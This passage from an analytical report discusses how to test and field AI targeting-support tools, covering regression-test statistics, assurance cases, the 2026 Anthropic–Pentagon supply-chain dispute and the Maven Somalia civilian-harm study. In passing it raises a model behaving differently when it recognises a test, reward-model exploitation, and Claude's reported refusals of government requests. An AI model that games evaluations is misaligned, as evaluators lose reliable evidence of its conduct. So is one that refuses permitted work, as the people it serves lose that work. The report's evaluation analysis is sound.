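Any change of model, prompt or data source should trigger a regression test. Changing one thing at a time helps, because if a new model and a new prompt arrive together, testers cannot tell which of them caused a lower score. A change to one sentence of the prompt might need only 100 scenarios at first, while a new model needs the full set. The contract has to require that the old version stay available for comparison and as a replacement if the new one fails.

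Testers should compare versions scenario by scenario as well as by average score, because the average can hide new failures. A new version might fail 30 scenarios that the old one passed and pass 30 that the old one failed. Its average would stay the same, even if all 30 new failures concerned hospitals. Testers should read the new failures one by one, and they need to repeat each scenario several times to separate a real change from chance. Software developers run such tests routinely, and the Pentagon requires them for autonomous weapons.

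### A new model with 30 days to deployment

For example, a unit might use a tool that writes short descriptions of sites from images and reports. When the vendor delivers a new model, the unit has 30 days, about 22 of them working days. Installing the model and adapting its instructions takes five days, and writing up the results and deciding takes another five. That leaves about 12 working days for judging the model's answers.

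Expert time limits how many scenarios can be tested, since a computer can produce thousands of descriptions overnight. Ten experts who each judge for six hours a day have 720 hours over 12 days. If two of them spend half an hour each on every description, 600 scenarios take 600 hours, which leaves 120 hours for cases on which they disagree. The scenarios and the facts behind them must be ready on the first day, and experts must already have judged the old model's answers to the same scenarios.

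Let $b$ be the share of scenarios that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, $c$ the share that changed the other way, and $n$ the number of scenarios. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy of about

$$\Delta\approx2.5\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}},\qquad \Delta=b-c$$

If the old model was right 95% of the time and $c$ is 2%, the smallest drop the test can detect with this reliability is 2.6 percentage points, to 92.4%. Testing the two models on different scenarios would raise this minimum to about 3.6 points. At 5,000 outputs a day, a 2.6-point drop means 130 more errors a day. A one-point drop means 50 more, and this test would miss it about seven times in ten.

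The results for each kind of shift are much less precise. With 100 scenarios on buildings that have changed use, the test can reliably detect only drops of about nine points or more. If testers check all six kinds of shift separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in four.

Reliably detecting a one-point drop in accuracy takes about 3,100 scenarios, which would need more than 50 experts if they reviewed them all. Experts can instead review only the scenarios where the two models' answers differ, because the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models' descriptions agree in substance 80% of the time, the same ten experts can cover 3,000 scenarios. This requires 1,000 hours beforehand to establish the facts, at 20 minutes a site, and a reliable way to tell which answers agree. Software that treats "is a school" and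 "was a school" as the same would exclude disagreements that the experts need to review. This method also measures only whether the new model is worse than the old one, so it doesn't reveal mistakes that both make.

After 30 days the unit would know roughly how the new model compares with the old one on the chosen scenarios. It would still not know:

- how often the new model errs in the field, where the mix of sites and the quality of the records differ;
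- whether it makes rare and very serious errors, such as one in 5,000;
- how reviewers respond to it, since its descriptions may be more persuasive;
- whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

More days would reduce the second and third gaps. Reducing the first requires evidence from the field, so on day 30 the new model should enter a side-by-side trial or the first stage of fielding rather than replace the old model everywhere. It is unclear whether either step would count as deployment under the Pentagon's rule.

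### An assurance case for the description tool

An assurance case sets out what someone has to believe in order to rely on a system, and on what evidence. For the description tool, the top claim might be: "Within its written domain, this tool describes sites accurately enough for an analyst to decide which ones to examine further." It would rest on these claims:

| | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
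|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The domain covers how staff really use the tool | Logs of use, interviews with analysts | Staff use descriptions to approve strikes |
| 2 | The version in use is the version tested | Signed record of model, prompt and data sources | An unannounced update |
| 3 | The error rate in tests is below the limit for each listed condition | Results on secret scenarios, with the number of trials | A leak, or an answer key copied from the database |
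| 4 | **Field conditions resemble the tests (weakest link)** | Comparison of inputs, checks on a random sample of sites, expert argument about what has stayed the same | A new theatre, a new decoy, records that have aged |
| 5 | The tool withholds output outside its domain | Tests at the edges | An input that breaks no written condition but misleads |
| 6 | Reviewers catch enough of the remaining errors | Planted errors at wartime pace | A busier day than any in the test |
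| 7 | Staff will notice a decline and stop using the tool | Sampling, incident reports, stopping rules | No spare staff to take over |

Claim 4 is the weakest because it concerns future inputs, and all the evidence for it comes from past ones. Running more of the same tests strengthens claim 3 but not claim 4. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the other six claims and 60% confident in claim 4. If the claims were independent, all seven would have a 44% chance of holding. Raising confidence in the other six to 99% would increase that chance to 56%, while raising claim 4 alone to 80% would increase it to 59%. The figures are invented and the claims are not really independent, but money for testing should go first to checks at real sites.

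Claim 4 should also have an expiry date. It could lapse after two weeks without new ground checks, or as soon as forces move to a new theatre or receive new rules of engagement. The tool would then go back to the side-by-side trial until someone renewed the claim.

### Objections

Secrecy protects the test scenarios but also hides flaws in the test from outsiders. For example, if the answer key comes from the same outdated database that the model reads, nobody outside the programme will find out. A second office with clearance can audit a sample of the answers, and the force can publish its methods, the number of trials and the error limits without revealing the scenarios. The force can also tell a vendor that its model fails when sensor data is missing without handing over the cases. The public would still have to trust the auditors, and no measure fully removes that problem.

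Testing every new model takes a lot of work but is feasible. Each model needs 720 hours of expert judging, so with 32 models a year, four from each of eight vendors, the judging alone takes about 18 experts working full time. These have to be experienced analysts, who are scarce in a war. The easiest way to reduce the work is to adopt fewer versions. Skipping every second release would halve it, and few units would suffer from using a model that is three months old. Applying EASA's rule for tools would reduce it further, since outputs that people fully verify anyway need less testing.

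Enemy adaptation is a harder objection to answer. Any set of scenarios covers only tricks that somebody has thought of, and an enemy has reason to look for others. Testers who keep attacking the system will find some of them first, and sampling and incident reports will help staff notice the rest sooner. But the decoy in the earlier example caused 150 errors before sampling was likely to detect it even once. The regime can't prevent such errors, so the force has to set the pace of fielding by how many it is prepared to accept.

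Vendors will train for a test that decides contracts, much as a language model learns to exploit its reward model. Fresh scenarios help, but even when nobody cheats, the score used to pick the winner tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose eight models are each right 95% of the time, and each answers its own sample of 600 scenarios. By luck alone, the best score will average about 96.3%, more than a percentage point above the winner's true accuracy. The remedy is to test the winner again on scenarios that were not used to choose it, and to put only the second score into the assurance case.

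## Deciding whether to field a system without a guarantee

A force that ran all of these tests would still have to decide whether to use its model without proof that it will behave in the field as it did in the tests. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which uses are acceptable without such proof and who should decide.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two days before the war with Iran began, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's limits on military use of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported most military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The two uses he refused were mass domestic surveillance, which he considered incompatible with democratic values, and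 fully autonomous weapons, mainly because of reliability. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered the Pentagon joint research on reliability, but it had not accepted.

Anthropic's reliability argument carries some weight because a developer usually knows more about its model's failures than its customers do, and Anthropic was arguing against a sale. But the argument also applies to uses that Anthropic did not rule out. A model that misreads a building makes the same mistake whether it launches a missile or adds the building to a target list. In the second case a person reviews the list, so Anthropic's position depends on how well that person catches mistakes.

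The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. In its view, the law already sets the limits and commanders are responsible for keeping to them, so a vendor that adds its own limits gains a say over operations it is not responsible for. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

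When the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the government, finding that the designation violated the company's right to free speech. She wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

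The department had made a second designation under another statute, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. This statute covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but the exclusion stands until the court rules otherwise.

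Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated in a 20 November interview that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

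Neither court decided whether language models are reliable enough for targeting, but the appeals court's reasons are relevant to that question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court's evidence included cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after deployment. At the hearing, one judge called the model "unpredictable" and another "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

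Those descriptions fit every RLHF model, including the ones that replaced Claude. Anthropic worried that a model would attack the wrong target with nobody to stop it, and the Pentagon worried that it would refuse a lawful order. No test can rule out either behaviour in the field. The Pentagon escaped Anthropic's contract terms by changing vendors, but it still cannot fully predict when the replacement models will refuse.

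### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's limits on weapons are close to Anthropic's. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work that aim to preserve "appropriate human judgment and accountability". OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says that firms like itself should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

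The Pentagon accepted a limit on autonomous weapons from OpenAI that resembles the one it had disputed with Anthropic, though the two companies may define and enforce it differently. OpenAI said when it announced its agreement that it had more guardrails than any earlier contract for classified use, including Anthropic's.

A model that ranks buildings for an officer does not direct an autonomous weapon, so the restriction on directing such weapons still allows this kind of targeting support. The ban on high-stakes automated decisions, for which OpenAI gives the example of a social credit system, could cover it, depending on what "automated" means. A person is clearly deciding if the officer checks the recommendations and rejects a third of them, but whatever the contract calls it, the decision is automated in practice if he accepts them all within seconds.

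### The case for stopping earlier and the case for moving faster

Critics such as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf consider current models too flawed for targeting support as well. Their case is strongest when targeting is fast. Leading models still invent content in answers to short factual questions, and reviewers with a few minutes per target will miss some of it. If review catches little, a ban on fully autonomous weapons protects few people, because the model's errors reach the strike list anyway. Their case is weaker for narrow tools. A high error rate on general questions does not establish the error rate of a tool that only lists records older than a year, and such a tool could prevent wrongful strikes.

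Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also leads to deaths. A launcher that analysts find an hour late may already have fired. They add that adversaries will not wait, so a force that insists on proof could face an enemy that finds and strikes targets first. Palantir made a related argument in November when it said Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them.

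Both arguments are persuasive when minutes matter, as in missile defence, but less so when the targets are fixed buildings. An adversary's speed also does not show that an unreliable system would help, because a force that strikes decoys faster runs out of missiles sooner.

The supporters' third argument, that human targeting has no formal guarantee either, is correct. Nobody has proved that an analyst will recognise a school, and officials traced the Minab strike largely to human failures. If a tool halved wrongful strikes, a force that refused it for lack of a proof would kill more people. The decision therefore depends on how often people and models err, and the missing guarantee cannot settle it alone.

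### The comparison with human error

Human error rates are only partly known, and the parties dispute them. *US Forces in Somalia*, a tally by the British civilian-harm monitor Airwars, estimates that US forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, in 37 incidents. US forces confirm five deaths in five incidents. There were 302 declared US actions over the period, so roughly 12% of actions killed civilians by Airwars' count and under 2% by the US count. The Airwars share is approximate because its tally also includes likely US strikes that nobody declared. Some of the strikes came after Maven reached Somalia, so these figures do not measure human error alone.

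Neither figure measures targeting errors, because a strike on the right target can kill a bystander, and the military may record men killed in a strike on the wrong target as militants. Laboratory experiments measure errors more exactly, but under conditions less like war. In the aircraft identification experiment, West Point cadets got 77% of the practice cases right, which is little evidence of how accurate analysts are when they have satellite images and a day to study them.

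Human errors also tend to be less uniform. Suppose a system assesses $n$ sites a day and errs on each with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors on any two sites. The standard deviation of the daily number of errors is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

At 5,000 sites a day and a 1% error rate, the average is 50 errors a day, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 7 and a day with 100 errors practically never happens. If the correlation between them is only 0.01, the standard deviation is 50 and days with 100 errors are common. A new decoy might fool some analysts in a team, but it would probably fool every copy of the same model.

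Analysts who read the same database under the same deadline also make correlated errors, so the difference between them and a shared model is one of degree. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a known fault for all users at once, provided the fix passes a regression test, whereas a force has to retrain analysts one by one.

People can be held responsible, which gives them a reason to be careful, but in practice this happens less often than the principle suggests. A US drone strike in Somalia in 2018 killed a woman and a child. The Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept published, found that staff had followed standard procedures. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged no other civilian casualties from its operations in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020). Commanders also remain responsible when they use a model. But if a commander can't find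 out why the model ranked a building highly, an investigator has less evidence for judging whether it was reasonable to trust the ranking.

In a fair comparison, staff working alone and staff using the tool would assess the same cases at wartime pace, using cases whose facts had been established on the ground. Comparing staff against the model by itself would not show how each changes the other's errors. Testers would count wrong nominations and missed targets separately. They would need about 2,300 verified cases for each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate.

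Past strikes could supply some of the evidence if forces recorded which ones involved AI. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them, according to Airwars. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), based on a joint investigation with Airwars, reports that the strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used. If the command cannot tell which strikes involved AI, nobody can calculate separate error rates for strikes with and without it.

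### Maven in Somalia

The closest thing to a public comparison appeared on 18 November 2026, when The Intercept and Airwars published a study by Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven's first image-recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. The study compares the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

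| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because if the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in four.

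The study cannot establish that Maven caused either change, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. Shortly before the software arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military then loosened its rules, which had required near certainty that a target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar area with the same new rules but no Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

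The software may also have affected few of the early strikes. According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. How long it stayed disconnected is unclear from this account, but strikes planned during that time cannot be evidence about its effects.

The study is more useful for checking claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi finds no evidence of either benefit. Public figures on how Maven performs under distribution shift are rare, but Manson's book, as Bot Mutiny relays it, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*. They also concern early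 image recognition, and today's language models could do better or worse.

Palantir replied that its technology protects civilians and better prepares US forces to win wars responsibly and precisely. The published reply includes no error rates. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

### The baseline, reversibility and time for checking

People who agree on a tool's error rate can still disagree about fielding it, because they compare it with different alternatives. Suppose staff alone nominate 300 targets a day and get 2% wrong, while staff with the tool nominate 1,000 and get 1% wrong. The tool halves the error rate, but wrong nominations rise from six a day to ten. If the force would have attacked 1,000 targets a day without the tool by rushing its staff, the tool probably saves lives. If the force can reach 1,000 only with the tool, the right comparison is with the smaller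 campaign, and supporters have to show what the extra 700 strikes achieve.

A model can be good enough to sort reports without being good enough to rank targets for a strike that day, because a wrong description that an analyst rejects wastes a few minutes, while a strike on the wrong building is permanent. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State near Barisha, in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor said he was a farm worker on his way home and that the attack killed two friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the irreversible error was treating it as hostile.

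Delay can be irreversible too, so the cost of waiting has to enter the calculation. With $p$ and $L_w$ again the probability of a real target and the harm of a wrongful strike, let $k$ be the share of wrongful strikes that a further check would prevent and $c$ the harm that delay causes if the target is real. Ignoring the cost of the check itself, waiting is better when

$$(1-p)\,k\,L_w>p\,c$$

If there is a 95% chance that the target is real, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and the commander considers a wrongful strike as bad as 19 missed targets, then waiting for the check is better unless the delay does at least 80% as much harm as losing the target altogether. A delay would rarely do that much harm if the target is a fixed building, but it might if the target is a launcher about to fire.

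The time available for checking depends partly on choices made before the fighting. OpenAI warns that AI can act on outdated context at speed and scale, which makes mistakes harder to detect before they spread. A force can let the tool sort thousands of reports an hour and still limit its recommendations to the number reviewers can examine, though this gives up some of the speed that supporters want. A commander who rejects any such limit accepts errors that nobody has had time to look for.

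Adoption becomes harder to reverse over time. The deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders this year that Maven would become a program of record, which secures its place in the military's budget and plans. Removing Claude took months. Conditions for withdrawal are easier to set before staff depend on a tool.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. Suppose a force will accept an error rate of 1% and tests a model on 300 independent cases that represent field conditions. By the rule of three, zero errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Seven or more errors would show with similar confidence that the rate is above 1%. With one to six errors, neither supporters nor critics could prove their case. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would make at least one error in 78% of such tests, leaving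 its supporters unable to show that it meets the limit.

Supporters can fairly object that a strict burden of proof keeps out tools that are better than current practice, which never had to pass such a test. Critics can reply that they cannot meet the burden themselves, because the armed forces hold the strike records, model logs and investigation results. In the Somalia study, for example, Airwars still could not tell which strikes had used AI, even after years of collecting reports.

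In the Anthropic case, the appeals court required only that the government's concern about Claude be reasonable, not proof that the model would fail in an operation. The Pentagon could exclude a model on evidence of a few refusals and its general unpredictability. If it applied the same standard to models that recommend targets, a reasonable concern that one might misidentify a school would be enough to keep that model out until testers had resolved it. The law does not require the Pentagon to do this, because the ruling covers which suppliers the government may exclude, not which systems it may rely on.

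NSPM-11 sets no error rate, and a treaty is unlikely to settle the question soon. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that a UN conference ended on 21 November with states agreeing only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, under a definition that excludes systems like Maven.

The burden of proof can vary with the use. For a strike on a fixed site, it should fall on the force, which holds the records, can send someone to check the facts, and chooses when to attack. For a tool that sorts reports, a side-by-side trial with few serious errors may be enough. Defence against incoming missiles is harder, because a crew that waits for better evidence may be killed before getting it. A force might reasonably accept a tool that has only been shown to do better than its crews, provided that the comparison included friendly and civilian aircraft that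 the tool must not shoot down.
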